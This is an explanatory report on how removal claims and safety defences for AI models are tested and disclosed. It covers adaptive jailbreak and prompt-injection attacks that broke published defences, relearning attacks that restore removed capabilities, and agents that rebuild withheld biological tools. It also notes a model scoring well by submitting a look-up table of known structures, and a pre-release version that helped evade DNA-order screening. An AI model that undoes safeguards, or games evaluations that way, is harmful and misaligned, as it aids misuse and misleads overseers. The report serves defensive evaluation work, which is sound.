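The norms seem to have improved researchers' judgement of image defences more than the defences themselves. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the high bar for testing with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that attract attention. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that in June 2021 the leaderboard's top model for a standard set of small pictures labelled 92% of ordinary images correctly but only 67% under attack.

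Defences themselves have improved slowly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds none that is practical at scale, comes with a proof and withstands the full range of relevant attacks all at once. Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up, but it scales poorly, lowers ordinary accuracy and does not protect against kinds of input change that were absent from training.

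When researchers turned to language models, many stopped following the norms. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the researchers' adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

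Two of the defences worked by making the user's request more prominent in the prompt. Against a standard list of known attacks, the success rate was as low as 1%. An automated search that adapted to each defence raised it above 95%. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. The twelve defences also included circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* compared with filtering.

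Nasr and colleagues blame developers' habit of testing defences with fixed lists of old attack prompts, or with a general-purpose automated attack that uses little computing and is not adapted to the defence. They consider this worse than the practice in image research a decade earlier, and they include unlearning among the fields with a similar record. They gave their own attackers generous computing budgets to find out whether each defence could fail. The 90% figure therefore does not measure how much effort an attack takes, which a removal claim would need to show.

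*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security tests of AI agents still use a fixed attack and that most do not report how often the defence blocks legitimate activity.

Even a perfect adaptive attack can miss some errors. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies how many of a system's refusals are due to its guardrail. The guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending on what text the evaluators let it read, even though the attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same. Removal tests risk a similar error when a model refuses to answer and the author credits the low score to unlearning or filtering.

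Too few people do the retesting. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that ten papers proposed defences for every one that re-evaluated them. Carlini co-wrote all four retesting studies described here, from 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025, and also worked on Qi and colleagues' retest of TAR and RepNoise. Under the norms, developers should attack their own work, but the most important corrections have come from a small group of outsiders.

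### AI agents that test defences

AI agents could make up for the shortage of testers, because an agent can read the paper and code for a defence and write a new attack for it. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single attack had worked against all thirteen defences, but that reasoning applies to fixed attack programs rather than to agents.

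*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break 75 image defences, of which 51 are researchers' own code and 24 are tidy versions written for a teaching course. In the study's final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the teaching versions but only 30% of the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, did almost as well on the teaching versions (75%) but broke only 13% of the real ones. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences. The agents of late 2026 are far more capable, so these figures are not a limit on what AI can do now. The gap between the two sets still shows that success on clean exercises can greatly overstate a tester's ability.

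*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the broader task of repeatedly modifying attack algorithms for language models and keeping the changes that worked better. The resulting algorithms outperformed all the existing methods they were compared with, more than thirty in total, and also worked on models and tasks that the agents had not used to develop them. The researchers regard this as a lower limit on what such agents can do and a step towards fully automated adaptive testing.

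Relearning tests seem well suited to this approach. A developer could give an agent the treated model, a description of the treatment and a fixed amount of computing power, then ask it to restore the capability. A success would be as convincing as a human tester's. If the agent failed, readers would need to know how good it was. The developer could show this by having it attack several treatments that others had already broken. For dangerous subjects, the agent would need secure facilities, because success would produce a hazardous model.

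### Where the parallel breaks down

The researchers who set the standards for adversarial examples doubt that those standards are enough for language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models. The paper, which appeared at a conference in 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, discusses both unlearning and models that resist fine-tuning.

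The most important difference is that image attackers could change only the image, and only by ε. If they could also have fine-tuned the classifier, they could simply have trained it to make mistakes. An attacker who retrains a language model can change every weight as well as the prompt. Rando and colleagues point out that there are often a thousand times as many weights as inputs, and that the tester has many more settings to get wrong. A failed relearning attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than a failed attack on an image classifier.

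The lack of a fixed limit on retraining may also explain why adversarial training worked better for images than TAR has for language models. Both methods train against simulated attacks. An image developer can simulate attacks over the whole permitted range because the threat model fixes ε in advance, but no fixed range covers every length of retraining. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of tampering, for longer, or during pretraining. That might help, but it would not limit how much retraining an attacker can do.

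Success is also harder to define than in image classification, where a label is either right or wrong. People can disagree about whether an answer gives real help with a weapon. Researchers often use another language model as a judge, but some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. People without expertise also have trouble telling whether dangerous instructions would work. Unlearning has the same problem when the goal is to remove a subject such as bioweapons rather than known records.

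Image researchers also had harmless test data. CIFAR-10, one of their standard datasets, contains 60,000 small pictures of things like trucks, and anyone could publish every image that fooled a model. A tester who restores a model's knowledge of dangerous biology cannot publish the training texts, the model or its best answers. Other researchers then have much less to check, so a mistake in the test may go unnoticed for longer.

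In two respects, however, removal claims should be easier to test than the safeguards on a chatbot. First, the weights of a released model stay the same, whereas companies update their chatbots without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Second, a relearning test adjusts weights, which can change by tiny amounts, so it uses the kind of gradient-based search that made automated attacks on images so effective. Gradients work poorly for finding jailbreaks because words cannot change by tiny amounts, which is why skilled people still find better prompts than automated methods do.

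Some researchers are more hopeful. They suggest that the problems may look harder only because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, and that newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that newer models may have improved against typical attacks but have barely improved against the strongest ones. The strongest attack matters more when the goal is to remove dangerous capabilities, because one successful attacker can share the restored weights.

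They recommend that researchers who want scientific progress work on narrow problems with exact definitions, as image researchers did when they fixed ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. In capability removal, the equivalent is to remove something harmless that the model learned in pretraining, such as Perl programming or medical knowledge, with an agreed retraining budget and an otherwise identical untreated model for comparison. Carlini and colleagues defended the image limit on the grounds that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although passing is much weaker evidence of robustness. The same reasoning probably applies to capability removal. A method that cannot durably remove knowledge of Perl is unlikely to remove hacking skill, but success with Perl would justify testing the method on the dangerous subject.

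## Releasing models and code so that outsiders can check

Outsiders have made most of the important corrections to published defences, but they can test only what developers share. To check a removal claim, they may need the treated model, an otherwise identical untreated model, and the code and data used to make both. Most of these would also be of some use to an attacker.

| Item | What a checker can do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
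|---|---|---|
| Treated weights | Run new relearning tests and look for leftover knowledge in the activations | Try to restore the capability |
| Untreated twin | Measure how much the treatment changed and whether retraining closes the gap | Use the capability directly |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when in training the capability appeared or disappeared | Use a version saved before the treatment |
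| Training code | Look for mistakes and repeat the treatment on another model | Learn how the treatment works, and so how to undo it |
| Attack code | Repeat the developer's attack with other random seeds and settings | Reuse it on other models |
| Filter rules | Estimate what the filter missed and what it discarded by mistake | Find texts worth training on |
| Evaluation questions | Rescore the model and spot questions that are easy to guess | Learn which knowledge matters |

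The treated weights are the most important thing to release, because a tester who has to recreate a treatment cannot be sure of doing it correctly. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested TAR and RepNoise by attacking the models the developers had released.

When researchers apply unlearning to a public model, outsiders can already download the original for comparison. A developer that filters pretraining data has to plan for a comparison model from the start, because it requires a second training run on the unfiltered data.

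Intermediate checkpoints can show which part of an intervention produced its effect. For example, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* treated the first 500 billion tokens of training data differently from the last 50 billion. Outsiders could estimate how much each stage contributed by comparing filtered and unfiltered checkpoints from the point where the filtering rules changed.

Code records choices that an author may not think worth describing, such as the fixed order of the training examples in the RepNoise test.

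### What the Deep Ignorance release made possible

EleutherAI released filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) and invited other researchers to look for cases where filtering was less tamper-resistant than its own tests suggested. In October 2026, a team led by Domenic Rosati disputed the durability result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

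Rosati's team needed both models because the result they disputed was about the gap between them. With only the filtered model, they could have shown that rescaling its weights made retraining faster, but they could not have tested that gap. The release also made the test affordable, because the team could fine-tune existing models instead of paying for two pretraining runs.

The dispute is not settled, because the October team did not report trying to speed up the unfiltered model, and doing so might reopen the gap. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run that comparison. If EleutherAI had kept the unfiltered model private, outsiders could not have raised the objection in this form or tested it.

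Fourteen months is still a long time for a false claim to go unchallenged. At three million downloads a month, the rate for gpt-oss-120b, people would have downloaded a model more than 40 million times in that period. A developer that wants outside checks to influence whether it releases a model has to arrange them before it decides.

EleutherAI was unusually free to discuss its data and results because its researchers filtered out proxy knowledge, which they did not consider unsafe in itself. They say that private companies have the computing power and expertise for such studies but have reasons to keep their pretraining methods secret, including competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. These reasons apply mainly to the data, so a company could still release a pair of small models without publishing the text it trained them on.

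### Releases that leave something out

The Evo 2 and gpt-oss releases include weights but no version of either model trained on unfiltered data. Outsiders can retrain either model, but they cannot measure how much capability its filter removed. They also cannot repeat OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, because o4-mini's weights are not public.

Published code also stops working. *AutoAdvExBench* collected papers on image defences and could run the code from fewer than a quarter of them. Code for unlearning and tamper resistance relies on similar software libraries and will probably stop working too. A similar count for unlearning papers would show how many of their claims anyone can still check.

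### The case against full release

An untreated twin has the capability that the developer tried to remove. If a frontier developer removed dangerous biology capabilities from its best model and published the twin's weights as evidence, an attacker could use the twin instead. The developer could not recall the weights after publishing them.

This objection is much weaker for small models. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model probably gave attackers very little, because far more capable models were already free to download. But comparing small models with and without the intervention provides weaker evidence about a frontier model.

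A developer could also get around this problem by applying the same method to a harmless topic, such as knowledge of Perl programming, and publishing everything from that test while keeping the weapons version private. Failure on Perl would cast doubt on the private result, though success would not prove it.

The risk of publishing filter rules depends on where the rules came from. EleutherAI took its list of terms from papers on proxy knowledge, but an attacker could use a list written by weapons experts to decide which documents to collect. In that case, the developer could keep the list private, let a checker submit sample documents, and tell the checker which ones the filter would discard. The checker could then estimate the filter's error rates, and a cap on the number of documents would stop anyone from reconstructing the whole list.

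#### Gated and staged access

Developers can also give a few people access before deciding on a full release. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a way to watch for unexpected uses while it is still possible to change the safeguards, and they include several technical options:

- A fine-tuning service lets people retrain a model whose weights stay with the developer. They note that a developer using one as a step towards open release would typically not restrict the training data, since the aim is to see realistic misuse.
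- In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The two have to communicate for every piece of text the model generates, which makes it slow. Attackers may also manage to reconstruct the hidden layers, and researchers do not know how the difficulty changes with the size of the model or the share that stays hidden.
- Hardware locking ties a model to certified machines, but many smaller developers could not afford the specialised equipment.
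- Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted. Current systems can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, over a hundred times smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

For removal claims, the fine-tuning service seems the most practical of these. An outsider could choose the training data and settings, have the developer's servers retrain the model, and then test the result. The outsider would need to be able to vary the learning rate and the number of steps, because a service with fixed settings could make a weak treatment look durable. But the outsider could not examine the activations or try rescaling the weights, as Rosati's team did.

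Casper and colleagues also discuss proof of training, in which a developer uses cryptography to prove something about how it trained a model, for instance that it excluded a certain type of data, without revealing the rest. This currently requires too much computation to be practical for models with billions of parameters and trillions of data points. Even a perfect proof would cover only the contents of the training data, so it could not rule out that the model learned the capability from other text.

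#### Private questions

A developer who has seen the test questions can tune a model to them, even by accident, so outside testers have good reason to keep their own questions private. But other researchers can't check private questions for flaws. Researchers had to read the WMDP biology questions to discover how easy many of them are to guess. A tester with a private set should have another organisation check it for such flaws.

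### How much secrecy protects

Withholding code makes sense only if an attacker cannot easily recreate it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by a team from SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether AI agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. Some developers publish only part of the information about a tool to limit misuse, but this protection may fail if others can reverse-engineer the tool (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026).

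Each agent had 12 hours on a single GPU without internet access. The researchers gave it training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. They compared the agent's version with the original on one measure of performance, where 100% means the two scored the same. Four AI models made three attempts at each task in each condition.

The first tool, ProteinMPNN, suggests amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given protein shape. Claude Opus 5 averaged 101% from the abstract alone and 109.5% with the full paper. All four models together averaged 84.5% and 92.2%, so withholding the full paper lowered scores only modestly. However, ProteinMPNN's code is public, and the models may have memorized some of it during training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts.

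The second tool, which designs molecules, is a better test of secrecy because its code has never been public. Every model averaged between 99% and 102% of the original score, with or without the full paper. But this score only measures how many of the proposed molecules are chemically valid, so it leaves little room for improvement and does not show that the molecules are useful.

No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, even though the researchers tested only its ability to generate protein structures with no further requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by submitting known structures from a look-up table. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in its two best attempts, but almost none of its proteins contained sheets, one of the two main structural elements of natural proteins. The original code scored zero when the researchers ran it unchanged for 12 hours on the same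 hardware, so the agents may have had too little time.

An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, including the GPU. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code alone does not ensure control over a tool's capabilities. This seems right for simpler tools, provided that the attacker has the data. The agents received the data, so the study did not measure how much protection withholding it would provide. The researchers suggest exploring controls on data to reduce misuse.

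These results weaken the case for keeping the training code behind removal claims secret, since a capable agent may be able to rewrite it from the paper. They do little to weaken the case for withholding hazardous documents or the untreated weights of a frontier language model, which an attacker cannot rebuild in 12 hours on one GPU.

AI agents may also reduce the skill needed to restore a removed capability. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, warn that such agents could help people get round safeguards by modifying biological AI tools or building new ones. Estimates of how hard it is for an expert attacker to restore a capability may therefore need updating as agents improve.

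### Outside tests of a closed model

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let outsiders test versions of a model that the public never sees. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes one such assessment, in which OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of one model checkpoint with different safeguards. Some had all the safeguards planned for the public product. Others had the biological classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own refusals. A "railfree" version had neither the classifiers nor the refusals for biology.

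One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get past the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The table shows how often each version refused to take part.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Three versions with full production safeguards | 100% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
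| Railfree | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even with the classifiers off, so 2.1% was a serious weakness. The first version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that this help could still transfer to dangerous sequences. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied the updated version before the public release on 17 November.

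A tester with only the public product would have missed the problem, because the classifiers blocked every request. The weakness would have mattered if someone had found a way past the classifiers or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer. The updated version's 100% score comes from the same benchmark that exposed the weakness, so new requests would better test whether the fix works beyond that benchmark.

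#### What this access would add to a removal claim

OpenAI fixed a refusal problem and did not claim to have removed a capability. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the same DNA-screening test, so the ability was still there. If a developer did claim to have removed such an ability, a low score from a railfree version would be much better evidence than a low score from the public product, because an outsider could rule out refusals and classifiers as the explanation.

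SecureBio's other results show how capable the model is. It scored about 61%, excluding refused questions, on a test of practical virology where the expert baseline is 21.6%. On the tool-rebuilding tasks, the railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6%. The look-up tables that GPT-5.6 Sol produced are a reason to inspect the rebuilt tools before drawing strong conclusions from those scores.

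The railfree version can't serve as a control for changes to the pretraining data, because every version shares that data. If OpenAI had filtered out dangerous biology before pretraining, every version would have had the same gap in its knowledge, and comparing them would not have revealed the filter's effect. An older model is a poor substitute for a control. The railfree GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8% on the DNA-screening test, three points higher than its successor, but the two models differ in many ways.

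SecureBio also did not test how easily someone could retrain the model. Its assessment consisted of knowledge questions, agent tasks, a refusal benchmark and manual questioning by virologists, none of which involves changing the weights. The assessment therefore cannot support a claim about how much effort it would take to recover a removed capability. Testing that would require a fine-tuning service and more time. SecureBio had only a week with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks from first access to final report.

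Readers also have to trust the people involved. SecureBio says that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. For every assessment, SecureBio follows published principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for transparent independent testing. But an outside tester normally has to trust the developer's claim that the versions it receives share a checkpoint with the public model.

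The public product can also change after the test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the results of regularly rerunning 542 biology prompts on models already in use. Most scores barely changed over a month, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A removal claim should be less sensitive to such changes, because new classifier settings do not alter what the weights contain, but it would need a new test if the developer retrained the model.

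This kind of access has become more common. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also covers a railfree version, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a government team's tests of OpenAI models on a simulated company network with the cyber safeguards disabled. Giving testers the checkpoint from before a removal treatment as well would be a fairly small step, at least for treatments applied late in training.

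### Legal protection for testers

Invited testers have the developer's permission, but other researchers may risk legal action or losing their accounts. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to take action against people who test its models in good faith and follow stated rules. Casper and colleagues report that many open-weight developers want to enable research and some take part in programmes for reporting flaws. However, some major developers do not consistently offer safe harbours, and put legal or technical obstacles in the way of testing their safeguards.

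A licence that forbids users to remove safeguards is a particular problem for removal claims. Read literally, it would forbid relearning tests, in which testers deliberately try to undo a safeguard. A developer that makes a removal claim about a model released under such a licence should add a written exception for testers. The exception could require testers to work on secure machines, keep hazardous outputs and restored weights private, and report their findings to the developer first. It should also set a date after which testers may publish their general conclusions, so that the developer cannot suppress an unwelcome result.

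Under a safe harbour, the developer can waive only its own rights, so testers who handle dangerous biological information still have to comply with criminal law and export controls. Permission also does not help if the model refuses the tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did when Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include it in their study.

Invited access cannot replace the protection that public release provides, because the developer chooses whom to invite. The researchers who showed that many image defences didn't work chose for themselves which ones to test.

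## Reporting standards and legal duties

Developers mostly decide whether to test a removal claim and what to publish about it. Several groups have written standards for what developers should disclose, and laws now require some disclosure. Of the standards and laws below, only the requirements in Xu and colleagues' unlearning survey are mainly about removal. The others deal with dangerous capabilities or safeguards in general, so a developer can often comply with them without showing that an intervention removed anything.

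### STREAM and three model reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in model cards. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and limited the first version to benchmark tests. For each criterion, a model card earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a fuller version. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a model card can meet the standard even if the tests were badly flawed, provided it gives readers enough detail to notice the flaws.

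Three of the criteria matter most for removal claims.

| Subject of the criterion | What earns full credit | What a developer can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Which versions the testers used, and which safeguards each one had | A version trained without the intervention |
| Active safeguards | Which safeguards were on, including unlearning, and how hard testers tried to get around them | Any attempt to get around them, if the developer explains why |
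| Alternative test conditions | Results under major changes, such as fewer safeguards | Those results, if the developer explains why nobody ran the tests |

McCaslin and colleagues included the second criterion partly because of unlearning. They warn that a test could suggest that a model lacks hazardous biological knowledge that an attacker could still retrieve. However, their example of an acceptable reason for not trying to bypass the safeguards is that the model did not refuse any questions. That makes sense for refusal training but not for unlearning, because an unlearned model often answers questions incorrectly instead of refusing them. A developer could give this reason for a superficially unlearned model and still earn full credit.

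Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They graded each benchmark test separately, leaving out criteria that did not apply. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The Claude 4 card's best result for any test was 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini card's was 5 of 19.

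The three cards did better together, with at least one of them fully or partly meeting 16 of the 23 criteria in the study's overall count. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a removal claim, because a developer who never defines failure can present almost any drop in a score as success.

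The study also shows that a test's format can hide a difference between two models. In the o3 card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required one correct option per question. When SecureBio later had the models select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A removal claim depends on a difference between a treated model and an untreated one, so the developer needs to show that the test could have detected such a difference.

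All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the cards came out before the standard. They chose these cards for their unusual detail, so the typical card at the time was probably worse. Reed and colleagues also think reporting has improved over time.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes that companies report results with and without safeguards, and finds that they rarely test both versions. For unlearning, this would provide the before-and-after comparison needed to support a removal claim. But a company that filters training data could comply by testing a single filtered model with its refusals on and off, which would not measure the filter's effect.

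### Counting untested routes as unknown

Xu and colleagues set out reporting requirements that apply directly to removal claims. Anyone making such a claim must describe the intervention, the model versions, the testers' access and the reference model. They must also show that the original model had the knowledge, because a method can't remove knowledge that was never there. The pass thresholds, the attack budgets and the times of any later retests must be fixed in advance. The report then covers the attacks, the uncertainty in the results and the computing costs.

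Under their rule for missing evidence, a test that the author does not report counts as unknown. The report must also distinguish a test that the model failed from one that nobody ran. To make the gaps visible, Xu and colleagues suggest listing every route by which the knowledge could come back and calculating two figures:

share tested = (total weight of routes tested) / (total weight of all listed routes)

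share passed = (total weight of routes tested and passed) / (total weight of all listed routes)

If every route has the same weight, an author who lists five routes, tests four and passes three would report 80% tested and 60% passed. These figures depend on how the author divides up the routes, so splitting the untested route in two would lower the share tested to 67% without any change to the model. They also leave out routes that the author did not think of. The list is more useful than the percentages because a reader can see what is missing from it.

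Published research falls well short of this standard. Xu and colleagues examined a selection of prominent studies and found that none of those that tested a model on its own, including the original WMDP and RMU paper, provided such a list.

They also require controls in recovery tests. Testers who retrain the treated model should retrain the reference model in the same way, and they should check whether the attack appears to "recover" text that the model never learned. These controls help distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. The requirements are brief, though, and lack a template or worked examples like STREAM's, so authors may interpret them quite differently.

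### Guidance on safeguards and open weights

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) describes a five-step process. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute recommends using third parties to gather or assess the evidence, and sees value in publishing a redacted version of the final justification.

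Many removal claims would be better if they started with a stated requirement. But the Institute meant its five steps for safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help from a deployed system, and they do not cover protection against model theft. The developer also chooses the kind of evidence, which can include tests on existing datasets, so a developer could follow all five steps for an unlearned model without anyone trying to retrain it. The fourth step assumes that the developer can improve a safeguard after release, which is impossible for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

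Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.AI, go further in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that developers should treat testing a model's worst-case capabilities under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing its weights. They also list other kinds of tampering for developers to consider, such as merging the model with another, compressing it, or steering its internal activations. They recommend that auditors have full access to the weights and that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data or methods.

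This is the clearest demand for tampering tests in any of the guidance, and an open-weight developer, Z.AI, helped write it. The survey by Casper and colleagues found no mention of safety-related data curation for some models, including Z.AI's. For GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Z.AI first gave the model to vetted security partners to test, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

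The framework is voluntary, and its advice on documentation is much less specific than its advice on testing. It recommends detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data, but does not ask developers to publish the cost or results of the fine-tuning attacks. Tse and colleagues also write that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user", which is true only in a narrow sense. The user can still teach the model that capability, as Maiwald and colleagues did cheaply with filtered protein models.

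Much of the missing guidance depends on unfinished research. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list priorities for AI safety research that include unlearning that resists retraining and tests of that resistance. They describe it as a research agenda, not a policy, so it creates no reporting duty.

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, groups data filtering, unlearning and distillation as "capability limitation" measures. It defines these measures by their aim of keeping harmful knowledge or abilities out of a model, so a developer can truthfully report using capability limitation even if the model's capabilities did not change.

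### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, these duties apply to only a small number of providers with the most advanced models. Providers can meet them by following the safety chapter of the voluntary July 2025 Code of Practice, but may also show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

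A provider that signs the safety chapter must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The law firm BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the report details how the provider identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. The Code also requires the provider to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and to describe the limitations of its safety measures.

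Parts of the Code come close to requiring a relearning test. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories "recognise the importance of continuously assessing" how well their mitigations work. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an appendix that requires testers to draw out a model's abilities using methods that match what likely misusers could do, such as fine-tuning. The Code also requires safety measures to be robust enough against adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider releases the model.

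The provider of an open-weight model probably cannot meet these requirements without trying to retrain the model. But the Code sets no attack budget and does not require providers to compare the model with an untreated one or report a recovery cost. A provider of a closed-weight model could reasonably argue that tests with prompts are enough.

The public also sees much less than the AI Office, which receives the full report. Signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. An outside researcher who doubts a removal claim may therefore never see the evidence for it.

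Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could use these powers to request the results behind a removal claim, or have its own experts test the model. This may matter more than the contents of the Model Report, because the Commission chooses what to ask and test. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

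#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is over 4,000 times the computing used to train each *Deep Ignorance* model, so the law does not cover most of the models that researchers have used to study capability removal.

Under the law, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, decides whether its mitigations are adequate and uses third parties to check them. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would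 endanger public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature later amended, takes the same approach. Large developers will have to publish a framework, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

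Neither state requires tampering tests. Both rely heavily on what companies choose to put in their own frameworks, a pattern in recent legislation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines this pattern by grading 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. If a company's framework does not mention retraining attacks, the company can comply with it fully without running one.

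California's ban on false statements may affect removal claims more directly. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that claimed to have "removed" biological weapons knowledge, based only on a lower WMDP score, could arguably break this rule. However, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That defence might well succeed, because many researchers have treated such scores as evidence of removal.

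#### The remaining gaps

| Source | Tests that change the weights | Evidence that the intervention caused the change | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Optional, if the developer explains their absence | Optional, if the developer explains its absence | The public, with sensitive details going to a third party |
| Xu and colleagues | Among the recommended recovery tests | Comparison with a stated reference | Readers of the study |
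| AI Security Institute | One possible kind of evidence | The developer chooses the evidence | Third parties, and ideally the public in redacted form |
| Tse and colleagues | Necessary before releasing weights | No specific comparison | No duty to publish the results |
| EU Code | Fine-tuning appears as an example | Robustness and limitations, but no untreated comparison | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
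| California and New York | Not required | Not required | The public, in summary |

No law in the table requires a developer to publish tampering test results or to show that an intervention caused a drop in capability. The voluntary standards cover most of what a complete report needs, but a developer would have to combine several of them to produce one.

### Objections to stricter reporting

Companies might object to the cost. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. That answers the objection well for tests a developer has already run, but tampering tests and untreated twins require extra work. Tampering tests usually cost little compared with training, as they did for the *Deep Ignorance* models. The objection is much stronger for an untreated twin of a frontier-scale model.

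The duty to disclose could also depend on what the developer claims. A developer that reports only that it filtered its data would have to describe the filter, while one that claims the capability is hard to restore would have to report the attacks it used to test that claim. Some developers might respond by claiming less, which would be a reasonable outcome if they lack evidence for the stronger claim.

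Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding a method than for withholding its results. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show commercially valuable or dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the model card. Readers must then trust the independent body, so its statement should at least specify what the body checked and what it did not see.

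Even a summary of an attack can help attackers. Those who read that someone restored a capability for $100 learn that the attempt is worthwhile. But if the model is open-weight, they can find this out for themselves, and the people deciding whether to release, host or regulate the model also need to know the cost. It is best to measure it before release, when the developer can still change its plans. If one unusual trick makes the attack cheap, the developer can publish the cost and share the trick only with trusted testers.

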